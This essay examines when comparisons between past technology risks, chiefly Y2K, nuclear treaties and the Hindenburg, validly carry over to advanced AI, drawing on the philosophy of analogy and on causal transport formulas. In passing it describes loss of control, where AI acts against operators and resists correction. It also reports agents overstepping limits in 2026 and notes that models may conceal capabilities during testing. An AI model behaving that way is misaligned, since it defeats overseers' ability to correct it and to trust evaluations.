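# Reasoning from past technology risks to advanced AI: which features carry over and when comparisons mislead

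## Why people compare AI with earlier technology risks

People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason by analogy with older technologies. Their examples include nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, aviation, the damage to the ozone layer, and Y2K, the fault in computer programs that stored the year as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. They find a feature that seems to have determined how a past hazard turned out, and infer that AI will turn out similarly because it has the same feature. Both sceptics and people worried about AI argue this way, sometimes from the same example.

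In June 2023, the British newspaper the Guardian printed letters from two readers who drew lessons for AI from Y2K, which one called a panic and the other called a disaster that people had prevented. Comparisons between AI and other risks were common at the time. On 30 May, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

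The two readers disagree partly about history, since people still dispute why computers caused so little disruption at the turn of the millennium. The quiet settles little by itself, because it could have followed either a false alarm or a successful repair. In TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, a security director at the consultancy CGI recalls that Britain spent billions on preparation, and that the whole affair began to look laughable when nothing much happened at midnight. He thinks the preparation probably averted much of the disruption, and warns that successful work on AI could look just as laughable afterwards. The columnist Peggy Noonan draws a third lesson in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, arguing that computers did not cause the expected havoc in 2000 but have been causing it slowly ever since.

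Even if historians agreed that programmers had averted a Y2K disaster, it would not follow that AI is dangerous, or that programmers could avert that danger too. Someone would have to show that AI shares the features that made Y2K dangerous and the features that let programmers fix it. Most of the difficulty lies in that step, and a few terms help to describe it.

### The parts of a comparison

In the Guardian letters, Y2K is the *source case*, the past episode from which a writer draws a lesson. Advanced AI is the *target case*, the situation to which the writer applies that lesson. A *risk variable* is a feature of a hazard that affects how likely, severe or manageable it is, such as whether engineers can find the fault by testing. *Transfer* is the inference that a risk variable found in the source case, or its effect, also holds in the target case. For example, "People fixed Y2K in time,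 so they will fix AI in time" is a transfer with an unstated premise about what made Y2K fixable.

A comparison with an earlier technology can involve several risk variables, and a person may accept it on one and reject it on another. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the statement that set AI beside nuclear war, then explained that his own view was milder. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) expected people to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had pointed out that annoying machines would come well before belligerent ones. But he worried that AI systems and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which a single flaw exposes every system of the same kind. A bare comparison with nuclear war does not separate his concern about shared flaws from his relaxed view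 of warning time.

A *disanalogy* is a difference between the two cases being compared. Any two cases differ in countless ways, but a difference matters when it changes the mechanism that the inference relies on. For someone who hopes to repeat the Y2K repairs with AI, the difference in dates does not matter, but it would matter a great deal if AI had no fault that engineers could locate.

Y2K and AI both involve computers and both produced alarming headlines. This is a *surface similarity*, a likeness in appearance or wording. A *structural similarity* is a likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome. An analogy is a *forced analogy* when someone claims that a feature of a past case carries over to a new one, although the mechanism behind it is missing or different there. To estimate how often a feared outcome happens, people can gather many past cases into a *reference class*,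 a set treated as similar enough to the new case to supply a base rate for it.

### What AI is supposed to endanger

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that may follow. Its dangers fall into three kinds. *Misuse* is deliberate harm done with a working system. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system that fails or that its operators misunderstand, as when faulty software disrupts a power grid. *Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be corrected or stopped. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic AI risk, describes how misuse could work with biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, few want to, and the two groups hardly overlap. An AI system that could teach the skill would enable more of the people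 who want to make such a weapon to do so.

The kind of danger affects which past technology is worth comparing with AI. For accidents, aviation offers a long record of what happened and what investigators learned. A precedent for losing control of AI is much harder to name, because past tools did not pursue goals of their own.

Officials and firms already have to act on such judgements. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then backed the government's call to move to newer encryption standards, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its models had found a new theoretical way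 to attack mathematical problems on which encryption relies, though one with no practical use yet. The agency and two other US government bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026) reported that security experts told firms to speed up their upgrades and investment but not to panic.

The Y2K comparison came back within hours. Daly (2026) put it in the headline *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*. The Czech daily Hospodářské noviny also made the comparison in *AI ohrožuje dnešní šifrování* ("AI threatens today's encryption"), but noted that this problem, unlike Y2K, has no date.

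The comparison between the Y2K bug and the weakness in current encryption is better than it may look, because in both cases a vast number of systems have a known weakness, a remedy exists, and the owners have to install it before the weakness does its damage. The main difference is that everybody could see the Y2K deadline in 1999, while the threat to encryption has no known date. This hardly matters if one infers only that organisations can replace a widespread component on a large scale, but it matters a good deal if one infers that they will finish in time. American and British officials have set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031, but the experts whom Arab News cited thought that viable quantum computers, which also threaten current encryption, could arrive sooner.

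There is a second disanalogy, and it seems to me at least as important as the first.

According to the agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A late encryption upgrade does not protect any data they have already copied, whereas a late Y2K repair still worked once installed.

### Why anyone consults history at all

Advanced AI has caused no catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, although AI agents did overstep their operators' limits on a smaller scale in 2026. This is unusual among regulated risks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that when a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is. They lack only the probability that this drug, at this dose, will cause it, and trials can estimate that. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list all the events that would need probabilities.

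So the evidence has to come instead from theory, tests of present systems, or other technologies, and each has its own weakness. Theory includes imagining scenarios in a structured way. For example, a US terrorism insurance programme required insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta, though no such attack has ever happened anywhere. Carpenter and colleagues want something similar for AI, with one group writing detailed scenarios and another estimating their likelihood and cost. The estimates would still depend on which scenarios the first group thought of.

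Tests of present systems are more concrete, but their results become outdated. In a 2024 RAND exercise, which the same paper discusses, researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. That finding applies only to the models of the time. Testers can also look only for hazards they have thought of, and a system might conceal what it can do.

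History shows how real institutions, with budgets and rivals, handled risky technologies, but those technologies were different from AI. Relying on history can also lead people to underestimate how bad things could get. Carpenter and colleagues, drawing on the writer Nassim Taleb, describe the Lucretius problem, which is the tendency to believe that the worst harm on record is the worst that can occur. A person who reasons only from past technologies assumes that AI can't cause worse harm than they did.

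### Four uses of a comparison

People compare AI with past technologies for at least four purposes: to estimate a probability, to borrow a policy, to show that a kind of failure is possible, and to explain an unfamiliar idea. They do not always say which purpose they have in mind, and what makes a past case suitable differs greatly from one purpose to another.

Estimating a probability demands the most. Insurers often model total losses over a period $t$ as

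$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes in the period and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. In the simplest version, the expected loss is the rate of catastrophes times their average size times the length of the period. With one catastrophe every fifty years and an average loss of 100 billion dollars (invented figures), it comes to 2 billion dollars a year. A motor insurer can read both quantities from past claims. Anyone who wants such a number for AI from history has to borrow the rate, the sizes or both from another technology, and needs a reason to think that they carry over.

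People often compare AI with an earlier technology without giving a reason to think the two are alike. Some sceptics, for example, place AI in a long line of scares, including fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Nearly all the warnings on that list proved wrong, but cases are included because people were alarmed and turned out to be wrong, which has no bearing on how AI works. Someone else could list warnings that proved right, such as those about the ozone layer, and reach the opposite conclusion.

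Borrowing a policy requires no base rate. It requires that whatever made the policy work also exists in the target case. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, argues that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology, and cites the treaties that limit military-grade nuclear production and the sale of materials for atomic weapons. Yet the same passage quotes an open letter of 2015 on autonomous weapons, whose signatories warned that these, "unlike nuclear weapons", need no costly or scarce raw materials. If that is right, a treaty that works by controlling materials loses its grip on such weapons, however alike the two dangers are in other ways. (Whether the specialised chips behind the largest AI systems could play the part of uranium is a separate question.)

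Eden's other model is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. A 2015 study that Eden cites found the risks at Asilomar "overwhelmingly immediate", whereas human-level AI then seemed at least fifteen years away. More than ten of those years have passed, so this difference in timing now counts much less against the comparison.

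One good case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in a lecture that AI could have its own Hindenburg disaster, referring to the hydrogen airship that burned in May 1937. The News International's *Could global AI race end in 'Hindenburg-style disaster'?* quotes his reasoning, which cites a promising technology, less testing than one would like, and "unbearable" commercial pressure. The disaster ended public interest in airships, and he thinks a similar moment is a real risk for AI. The precedent shows that one spectacular accident can destroy public confidence in a technology, but not how likely that is to end the public's use of AI. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because passengers could stop boarding airships, while people who lose confidence in AI may be unable to give it up. An essay from the Social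 Science Research Council examines how AI built into infrastructure keeps even people who have sworn off it dependent on it.

An analogy used only to explain an idea can be fictional. Eden recommends the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a careless pupil sets powerful forces to work and cannot stop them. The story isn't evidence, but it helps because it has the right causal relation, in which the trouble comes from an instruction that the apprentice gave and could not take back. *The Terminator* is more famous but explains the idea less well, because its machines hate people, while the serious arguments that Eden surveys concern systems that are indifferent to people. Audiences who know the film will tend to assume that the AI in these arguments hates people too.

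The Hindenburg comparison serves some of these purposes much better than others. It conveys Wooldridge's worry in a single word and shows that the sort of collapse he describes has happened once. It is a poor basis for estimating probabilities, since it is one case, chosen because it ended badly. It is hardly better as a guide to policy. The obvious remedy for a hydrogen airship was to fill it with helium, and anyone who wants to apply that remedy to AI must first identify what in an AI system corresponds to the hydrogen.

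## How to tell whether a feature of one case carries over to another

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between a source case and a target case, then concludes that the target shares a further feature of the source, or has a similar one. Paul Bartha describes this form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) and notes that both good and bad arguments fit it. In 1785 Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a new compound chemically similar to morphine and saw their tails curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed correctly that the compound would also relieve pain. Both arguments have the same form, so something else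 must make Schaumann's better.

Counting resemblances is the simplest test, but a count reveals little because the resemblances may have nothing to do with the feature in question. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds something to the probability of the conclusion. Bartha answers with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour and being the same length are logically alike in that everything matches itself, matching goes both ways, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do too, because the logic of matching has nothing to do with why swans flock. Similarly, Y2K and AI both involve computers and alarming headlines, but one could list many more such resemblances without learning whether engineers will be able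 to repair AI.

Textbooks also advise readers to weigh the differences between two cases and what is unknown about them, but people who do this can still disagree about the same argument. The logician Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument fairly plausible because his conclusion was modest, while Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the other planets.

### Causes as well as resemblances

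Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, improved on counting similarities in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. She listed the features of each case in its own column. Horizontal relations, across the columns, are the similarities and differences between the cases. Vertical relations, within a column, connect the features of one case to each other, usually as cause and effect.

She also used three terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the set of features both cases are known to share. The *negative analogy* is the set of known differences. The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target case. The conclusion of the argument always comes from the neutral analogy, because the other two contain only what is already known. Michael Wooldridge's warning that AI could have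 its own Hindenburg disaster can be laid out in these terms.

| Airships in 1937 | AI | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A promising technology under commercial pressure | The same | Positive |
| Passengers could stop boarding | Many people depend on AI built into infrastructure | Negative |
| One disaster ended public interest | Not known | Neutral |

Hesse accepted such an argument only if it met three requirements. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, the vertical relations must be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", and there must be no compelling reason to deny that similar causes operate in the target case. Third, the target case must not be known to lack a property or causal relation that is essential to the source case. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed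 the third requirement, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats these requirements as a real advance but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its crooked path, its noise and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. His argument was a good one even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction, only that they went together.

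Franklin added, "Let the experiment be made." A weak argument was enough for him because he could test its conclusion. People who worry about an AI catastrophe cannot safely run that kind of test, so they have more reason than Franklin had to ask for a causal connection.

Bartha also objects that Hesse judged which differences are essential without looking at the conclusion. A box differs from a rectangle in many basic ways, but a mathematician can still learn something about boxes from rectangles. In the Hindenburg comparison, passengers' ability to stop boarding matters a great deal if the conclusion is that the public will abandon AI, but hardly matters if it is that commercial pressure leads firms to skimp on testing.

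### Connected relations

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives a psychological account of analogy that covers relations in general, not only cause and effect. For example, comparing a battery to a reservoir works because both store energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter that both are often cylindrical.

Gentner distinguished *attributes*, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from *relations*, which hold between two or more things (the planet revolves around the sun). *Higher-order relations* connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. On her account, people interpreting an analogy discard attributes and try to keep relations. They choose among relations by what she called the *systematicity principle*, under which a relation that belongs to a connected system is more likely to carry over than an isolated one.

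Her main example is the comparison between the solar system and the atom. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron. The reason is that mass belongs to a system of connected quantities. The force between the sun and a planet is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_s m_p}{R^2}$$

where $m_s$ and $m_p$ are their masses, $R$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body does most of the moving. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the force law, but the lighter body still does most of the moving. Temperature appears nowhere in these equations, and changing it would alter none of the other relations.

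Surface similarities are shared attributes, such as the fact that Y2K and AI both involve computers, while structural similarities are shared relations. For example, one claim about Y2K is that owners made repairs because they knew the deadline, and that these repairs prevented failures. One can check whether each link in that chain has a counterpart in AI. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, still defines analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things related are alike.

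A connected system of relations can still be the wrong one. Gentner was explaining how people interpret an analogy, and she noted in a footnote that whether they should accept it is "a separate matter". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha shows that systematicity can mislead when used as a test of truth. His example is the argument that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is very cold, like Antarctica, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Present-day Mars therefore matches Antarctica more fully, but ancient Mars was more likely to have supported life, because cold hinders life.

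Comparing technology risks requires knowing whether a shared feature helped produce the past outcome or hindered it, which is easy to overlook. Suppose programmers repaired a past fault despite starting late. If work on AI has also started late, that makes the two cases more alike but the prospects for AI worse.

### Bartha's two conditions

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposed that a good analogical argument must meet two conditions. The first, *prior association*, requires the argument to state a clear connection, within the source case, between the known similarities and the feature the arguer wants to carry over. The second, *potential for generalisation*, requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. In particular, there must be no critical disanalogy between the two cases.

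A critic therefore begins with the source case alone. Suppose a mathematician has proved that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The critic lists every assumption used in the proof about rectangles and asks whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions. Boxes needn't share the features of rectangles that the proof doesn't use. Hesse requires the connection within the source case to be causal, but Bartha also accepts a proof or a strong statistical correlation.

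Judges reason in much the same way when they decide how far a precedent extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1932 British case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords held the manufacturer liable because the company could foresee that carelessness would injure consumers, and consumers could not examine the product first. A court later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose bad repair work caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

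A crane is far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, yet the ginger beer precedent applied to the lift and not to the crane. This was because the original reasoning depended on one feature, the chance to inspect. Under Bartha's conditions, anyone who applies a nuclear treaty or a software repair programme to AI likewise has to say which feature made it work, and then look for that feature in AI.

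An argument that meets both conditions may still not establish how probable its conclusion is. Bartha notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that there are good enough grounds to investigate it. In 1769, Joseph Priestley suggested by analogy with gravity that electrical force weakens with the square of distance. A hollow shell exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, and a hollow charged shell showed no electrical influence inside either. His argument made an inverse square law worth testing, but any figure for how much it raised the law's probability would be artificial.

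Many comparisons between AI and past technologies are arguments by analogy, although people often quote them as forecasts. Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough to make a stronger argument.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks the search for general conditions for a good analogy has been a mistake. He cites a series of once-respectable analogies that failed. For example, sound and water waves both travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves had one too, which they called the ether. Physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity theory.

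Norton points out that requiring a causal connection would not have exposed the error, because in the known cases the wave was causally connected with its medium. The analogy between heat and a fluid passes the same test. People can see what was wrong with these analogies only because they have since learned more about light and heat. A warning against weak analogies would not have helped anyone in 1820, when these looked strong.

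Norton also thinks that each attempt to tighten the rules creates new gaps. Hesse's rule needs a general account of what counts as a cause, and she listed several theories of causation that could not be expected to agree. Bartha's model allows four kinds of vertical relation, and for a single type of argument it specifies five factors that affect plausibility. Norton argues that, at crucial moments, somebody still has to balance the factors by intuition.

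Norton replaces a rule with what he calls the *fact of analogy*, a particular fact, true of both cases, that justifies the inference. In 1610 Galileo looked at the waxing moon through his telescope and saw points of light in the dark part, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the edge. Mountain peaks on Earth likewise catch the morning sun before the plains do. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, and used the geometry of triangles to calculate that the tallest was about four miles high.

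According to Norton, Galileo's argument depended very little on the Earth. He could instead have used a person's head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The argument depended on straight rays of light casting shadows on the moon, and it could be wrong if something else produced the moving patterns. Someone who doubted Galileo would therefore do better to study the moon than to ask how closely it resembles the Earth.

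Bartha accepts that no formal rule covers every analogy, but he argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Norton's approach gives people too little guidance. It works well when the shared fact is obvious, as it was for Galileo, but it offers no useful way to judge the many arguments where nobody is sure what the shared fact is, or whether there is one. Bartha thinks there is room for criteria and procedures that are not meant as a universal logic.

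Bartha's reply is persuasive for most AI comparisons. Nobody disputes that shadows form in the same way on the Earth and the moon, but people disagree about whether a powerful AI system would respond to repair as older software did. Norton seems right that no checklist can settle that disagreement, but it can help the two sides identify the fact they disagree about when they believe they are arguing about Y2K.

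These writers disagree partly about what makes an analogy strong. For Gentner it is the pattern of relations, whatever the relations are about, although she is writing about how people interpret analogies. Hesse and Bartha look at what connects the features of the source case, but differ over whether the connection has to be causal. Norton looks for a fact about the particular case. None of them thinks a long list of shared attributes is enough.

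### Comparing mechanisms step by step

Norton advises studying the target case, but people who knew enough about it to be sure that the comparison holds might not need the comparison. Philosophers call this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that several methods econometricians have proposed for carrying results from one population to another fall into this circle, because they require so much knowledge of the new population that one could work out the effect from that population alone.

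Animal experiments raise the same problem. A toxicologist tests a chemical on rats to avoid testing it on people. To know that rats are a good guide, the toxicologist apparently must already know how the chemical acts in people.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a solution, *comparative process tracing*, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. The investigator first learns how the mechanism works in the source case, stage by stage, then compares the two cases only at the stages where they are most likely to differ in ways that matter. Some early stages don't need to be compared, because any early difference that affects the outcome will also show up at a later stage. For example, if a chemical harms rats only after their livers turn it into a particular poison, a toxicologist may learn a good deal by checking whether human livers produce that poison, without exposing people to a harmful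 dose or comparing rats and humans in every respect.

The method also applies to technology risks. In the Hindenburg comparison, the middle step in the chain is that people who lose confidence in a technology stop using it. Researchers can examine this step before any AI disaster by asking whether people who already distrust AI manage to stop using it.

Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's method the best available analysis of extrapolation, but finds it no different in spirit from the older analogical approach and better mainly in its detail. The same article raises the possibility that some extrapolations don't require tracing a process. Franklin's lightning argument looks like one of them.

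The problem also arises within AI research. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reads Steel's book with large language models in mind and thinks that many of the difficulties in studying them are questions about the limits of extrapolation. A test of one model becomes a source case when someone applies the result to the next model. For systems that do not exist yet, Steel's method applies only to the stages of the mechanism that people can already observe, such as how firms test their products or how users respond to failures.

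### A formula for carrying a result across

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, approach the same problem mathematically. They object that researchers list "threats", or reasons why a result might fail elsewhere, but seldom state the assumptions under which it would hold. They suggest that listing threats makes a person look prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

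They call a result *transportable* if one can calculate it for the target population from experiments in the source population together with mere observation of the target. In their opening example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages:

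$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $x$ is the action, here the treatment, and $y$ is the outcome of interest.
- $do(x)$ means that somebody brings $x$ about, as an experimenter does. Merely observing people who chose the treatment is different, because they may be unlike the others.
- $z$ is a background feature that may change how well the action works, here age.
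- $P$ is a probability in the source case, and $P^*$ is a probability in the target case.
- $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the probability of the outcome in the source case when someone takes the action in a member of group $z$.
- $P^*(z)$ is the proportion of the target case that belongs to group $z$.
- $\sum_z$ means that one adds up the results for all the groups.

The researchers want the left-hand side, $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, which is the probability of the outcome if someone takes the action in the target case. The formula holds when the two cases differ only in how common each value of $z$ is. The action must have the same effect within each group in both cases, and it must not change which group anyone belongs to.

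An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between technologies. A computer system is testable, in this example, if engineers can trigger its fault on purpose before it does any harm, as Y2K programmers could by setting a clock forward. Suppose that 90% of the systems in some past episode were testable, that repairs succeeded in 95% of those and 30% of the rest, and that only 20% of the systems in the target case are testable.

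| Invented figures | Source case | Target case |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are testable | 90% | 20% |
| Repairs that succeed in testable systems | 95% | 95% (assumed to carry over) |
| Repairs that succeed in untestable systems | 30% | 30% (assumed to carry over) |
| Repairs that succeed overall | 88.5% | 43% |

The overall repair success rate in the source case is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.885$. In the target case it is $0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.43$. Someone who knew only the source case's overall rate would expect about twice as much success in the target case as the evidence supports. The rate falls because more of the systems are hard to repair, even though the engineers are as skilled as before and their methods work as well on each type of system.

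With these figures, the success rate in the target case is 30% plus 0.65 times the percentage of systems that are testable, so one would need to find out that percentage. If experts could say only that it lay between 10% and 40%, the expected success rate would lie between 36.5% and 56%. Counting testable systems is much easier than attempting thousands of repairs to see how many succeed, so the formula partly avoids the extrapolator's circle. But it assumes that the 95% and 30% rates still apply, and someone has to defend that assumption with knowledge of how repair works in both cases.

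### When reweighting does not help

Now suppose that repair works differently in the two cases. In the source case, engineers find the faulty line of code and rewrite it. In the target case there is no such line, so they retrain the whole system and hope that the fault disappears. Suppose retraining succeeds in 60% of testable systems and 10% of untestable ones. If 20% of the systems are testable, the true success rate is $0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.20$, or 20%.

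Reweighting the old figures cannot produce 20%, because any weighted average of 95% and 30% is at least 30%, even if every system in the target case is untestable. If the true rate had been between 30% and 95%, some set of weights would have reproduced it, but we could not have learned from the source case which weights to use.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences in a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They add an extra arrow to any variable that might be determined differently in the two cases. An extra arrow to $z$ means that testable systems may be more or less common in the target case, which reweighting can correct for. An extra arrow to $y$ means that the outcome may come about differently. In the simplest diagram of this kind, the effect can still be calculated, but only from observations of the target case, so the experiments in the source case don't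 help. If every variable has an extra arrow, the two cases may share no mechanism, and nothing carries over.

Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim. People who say AI will be repaired the way other software was leave out the arrow to $y$, usually without realizing it.

Reweighting can also go wrong when $z$ is only a stand-in for the feature that matters. In another example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers in Los Angeles record how well people speak the language, which has no effect on the treatment but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers have the same ages but learn the language earlier, the researchers should ignore the difference and use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If New Yorkers differ in age, the researchers may have to adjust for it. They cannot tell which situation they are in from data on language skill alone, so they have to know why the two cities differ.

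A change to the invented repair example shows how large such an error can be. Suppose people recorded only whether systems came with full documentation, not whether they were testable. In the source case, every documented system was testable, so repairs to documented systems succeeded 95% of the time. In the target case, only half of the documented systems are testable, so repairs to documented systems succeed at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.625$, or 62.5%. The rate falls because documentation no longer guarantees testability, even though repair works exactly as it did before.

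Another difficulty arises when the action changes $z$. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a drug trial in which cholesterol turns out to predict heart disease, after which manufacturers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol directly. The relation between the drug, cholesterol and disease may then differ from what it was during the trial, so the researchers need a different formula, which uses the cholesterol levels of people who take the drug in the new conditions. Repair could have a similar effect if engineers rebuilt some systems to make them testable, and the relevant proportion would then be the one after rebuilding.

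For most past technologies, people are unsure of the effect in the source case even before they try to carry it over. In the Los Angeles trial, the term $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ comes from an experiment in which researchers decided at random who received the treatment, but nobody assigned Y2K repairs or nuclear treaties at random. The firms that repaired their computers may have been better run than the firms that did not, and might have suffered fewer failures anyway.

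Pearl and Bareinboim describe later work on combining results from several sources. Researchers can sometimes work out an effect in a new setting from several studies even when no single study would be enough. This gives some support to judging past technologies feature by feature, since one technology might be informative about testing and another about cooperation between rivals, but there still needs to be a separate reason to think each lesson carries over to AI.

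### Five questions to ask of a comparison

Few comparisons between AI and past technologies have numbers to put into the formula, but the reasoning behind it applies without them. The following questions combine the requirements set by Hesse, Bartha, Steel, and Pearl and Bareinboim with Norton's insistence on particular facts. Gentner's account helps mainly with the first two, which are about replacing a general likeness with a specific set of relations. The Hindenburg comparison is the example throughout.

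1. Which risk variable is supposed to carry over, and what conclusion is supposed to follow from it? "AI could have its Hindenburg" might mean that hurried testing leads to a disaster, or that one disaster can end public use of a technology. These are separate transfers and need separate evidence. Here the conclusion is that a single spectacular accident would lead the public to give up AI.

2. What mechanism linked the variable to the outcome in the source case? A plausible account is that the fire frightened passengers, that they stopped boarding, and that airships could not survive without them. If the airship business was already failing for other reasons, the accident explains less of the outcome, and there is less to carry over. This has to be settled from the history of airships, before anyone mentions AI.

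3. Do the conditions for that mechanism hold in the target case? The airship mechanism needed customers who could leave. People can stop using a chatbot fairly easily, but not the AI inside a bank or a power grid, so the comparison may hold for some uses of AI and fail for others. If the cases differ only in how common each kind of use is, one can adjust for the difference as in the repair example.

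4. What in the target case could block the mechanism or reverse it? Even a frightened public might not stop governments from using AI if they were afraid of falling behind their rivals. An accident could also increase spending on AI, if firms sold new systems as protection against the old ones. A comparison can meet every condition under the third question and still fail because of something that had no counterpart in the source case.

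5. What observation would show that the transfer fails? For the Hindenburg comparison, it would be a serious and widely reported AI accident after which people went on using the same kind of system much as before. A smaller accident would give weaker evidence of the same sort. If the person making the comparison cannot name any such observation, it may still explain what they are worried about, but it gives nobody else a reason to expect it.

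## What happened with the Y2K bug and why its lesson is disputed

What Y2K can teach us about AI depends on why so little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People who worked on the repairs generally believe that the repairs prevented greater disruption, while sceptics believe that most systems would have coped without them. The fault itself was real. In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits could calculate the age of someone born in 1970 as 00 − 70, or −70 years.

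### How the fault worked

Many programs stored 1998 as 98 and took the 19 for granted. To find the time from July 1998 to July 2005, a program should subtract 1998 from 2005 and get 7 years. A program with two-digit years did this instead:

$$05 - 98 = -93$$

If the program then dropped the minus sign, a bank could charge a borrower interest for 93 years. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned that the fault could crash a computer, produce obviously wrong results, or produce wrong results that nobody noticed until much later.

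Two-digit years also put dates in the wrong order, so a credit card that expired in 2000 could look a century out of date. Programmers also had to fix related mistakes, such as programs that did not treat 2000 as a leap year or that used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. People also worried about *embedded systems*, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and factory machines, which owners often could not reach or alter.

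According to Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the Y2K bug differed from earlier software errors because it could make very many systems fail at the same time. Martyn Thomas led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s.

### Why two digits lasted so long

In the early 1960s, memory on a large IBM computer cost about a dollar per byte, and a punched card held only 80 characters. Storing years as two digits saved money, and few programmers expected their programs to still be in use in 2000. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. By 1999 a dollar bought about a million bytes, but two-digit years persisted because newer programs still had to exchange data with older ones.

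Official standards reinforced the habit of writing years with two digits. A 1968 US federal standard specified six-digit dates for exchanging data between computer systems. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist who had helped create the ASCII character code, warned in print about two-digit years in 1971, to little effect.

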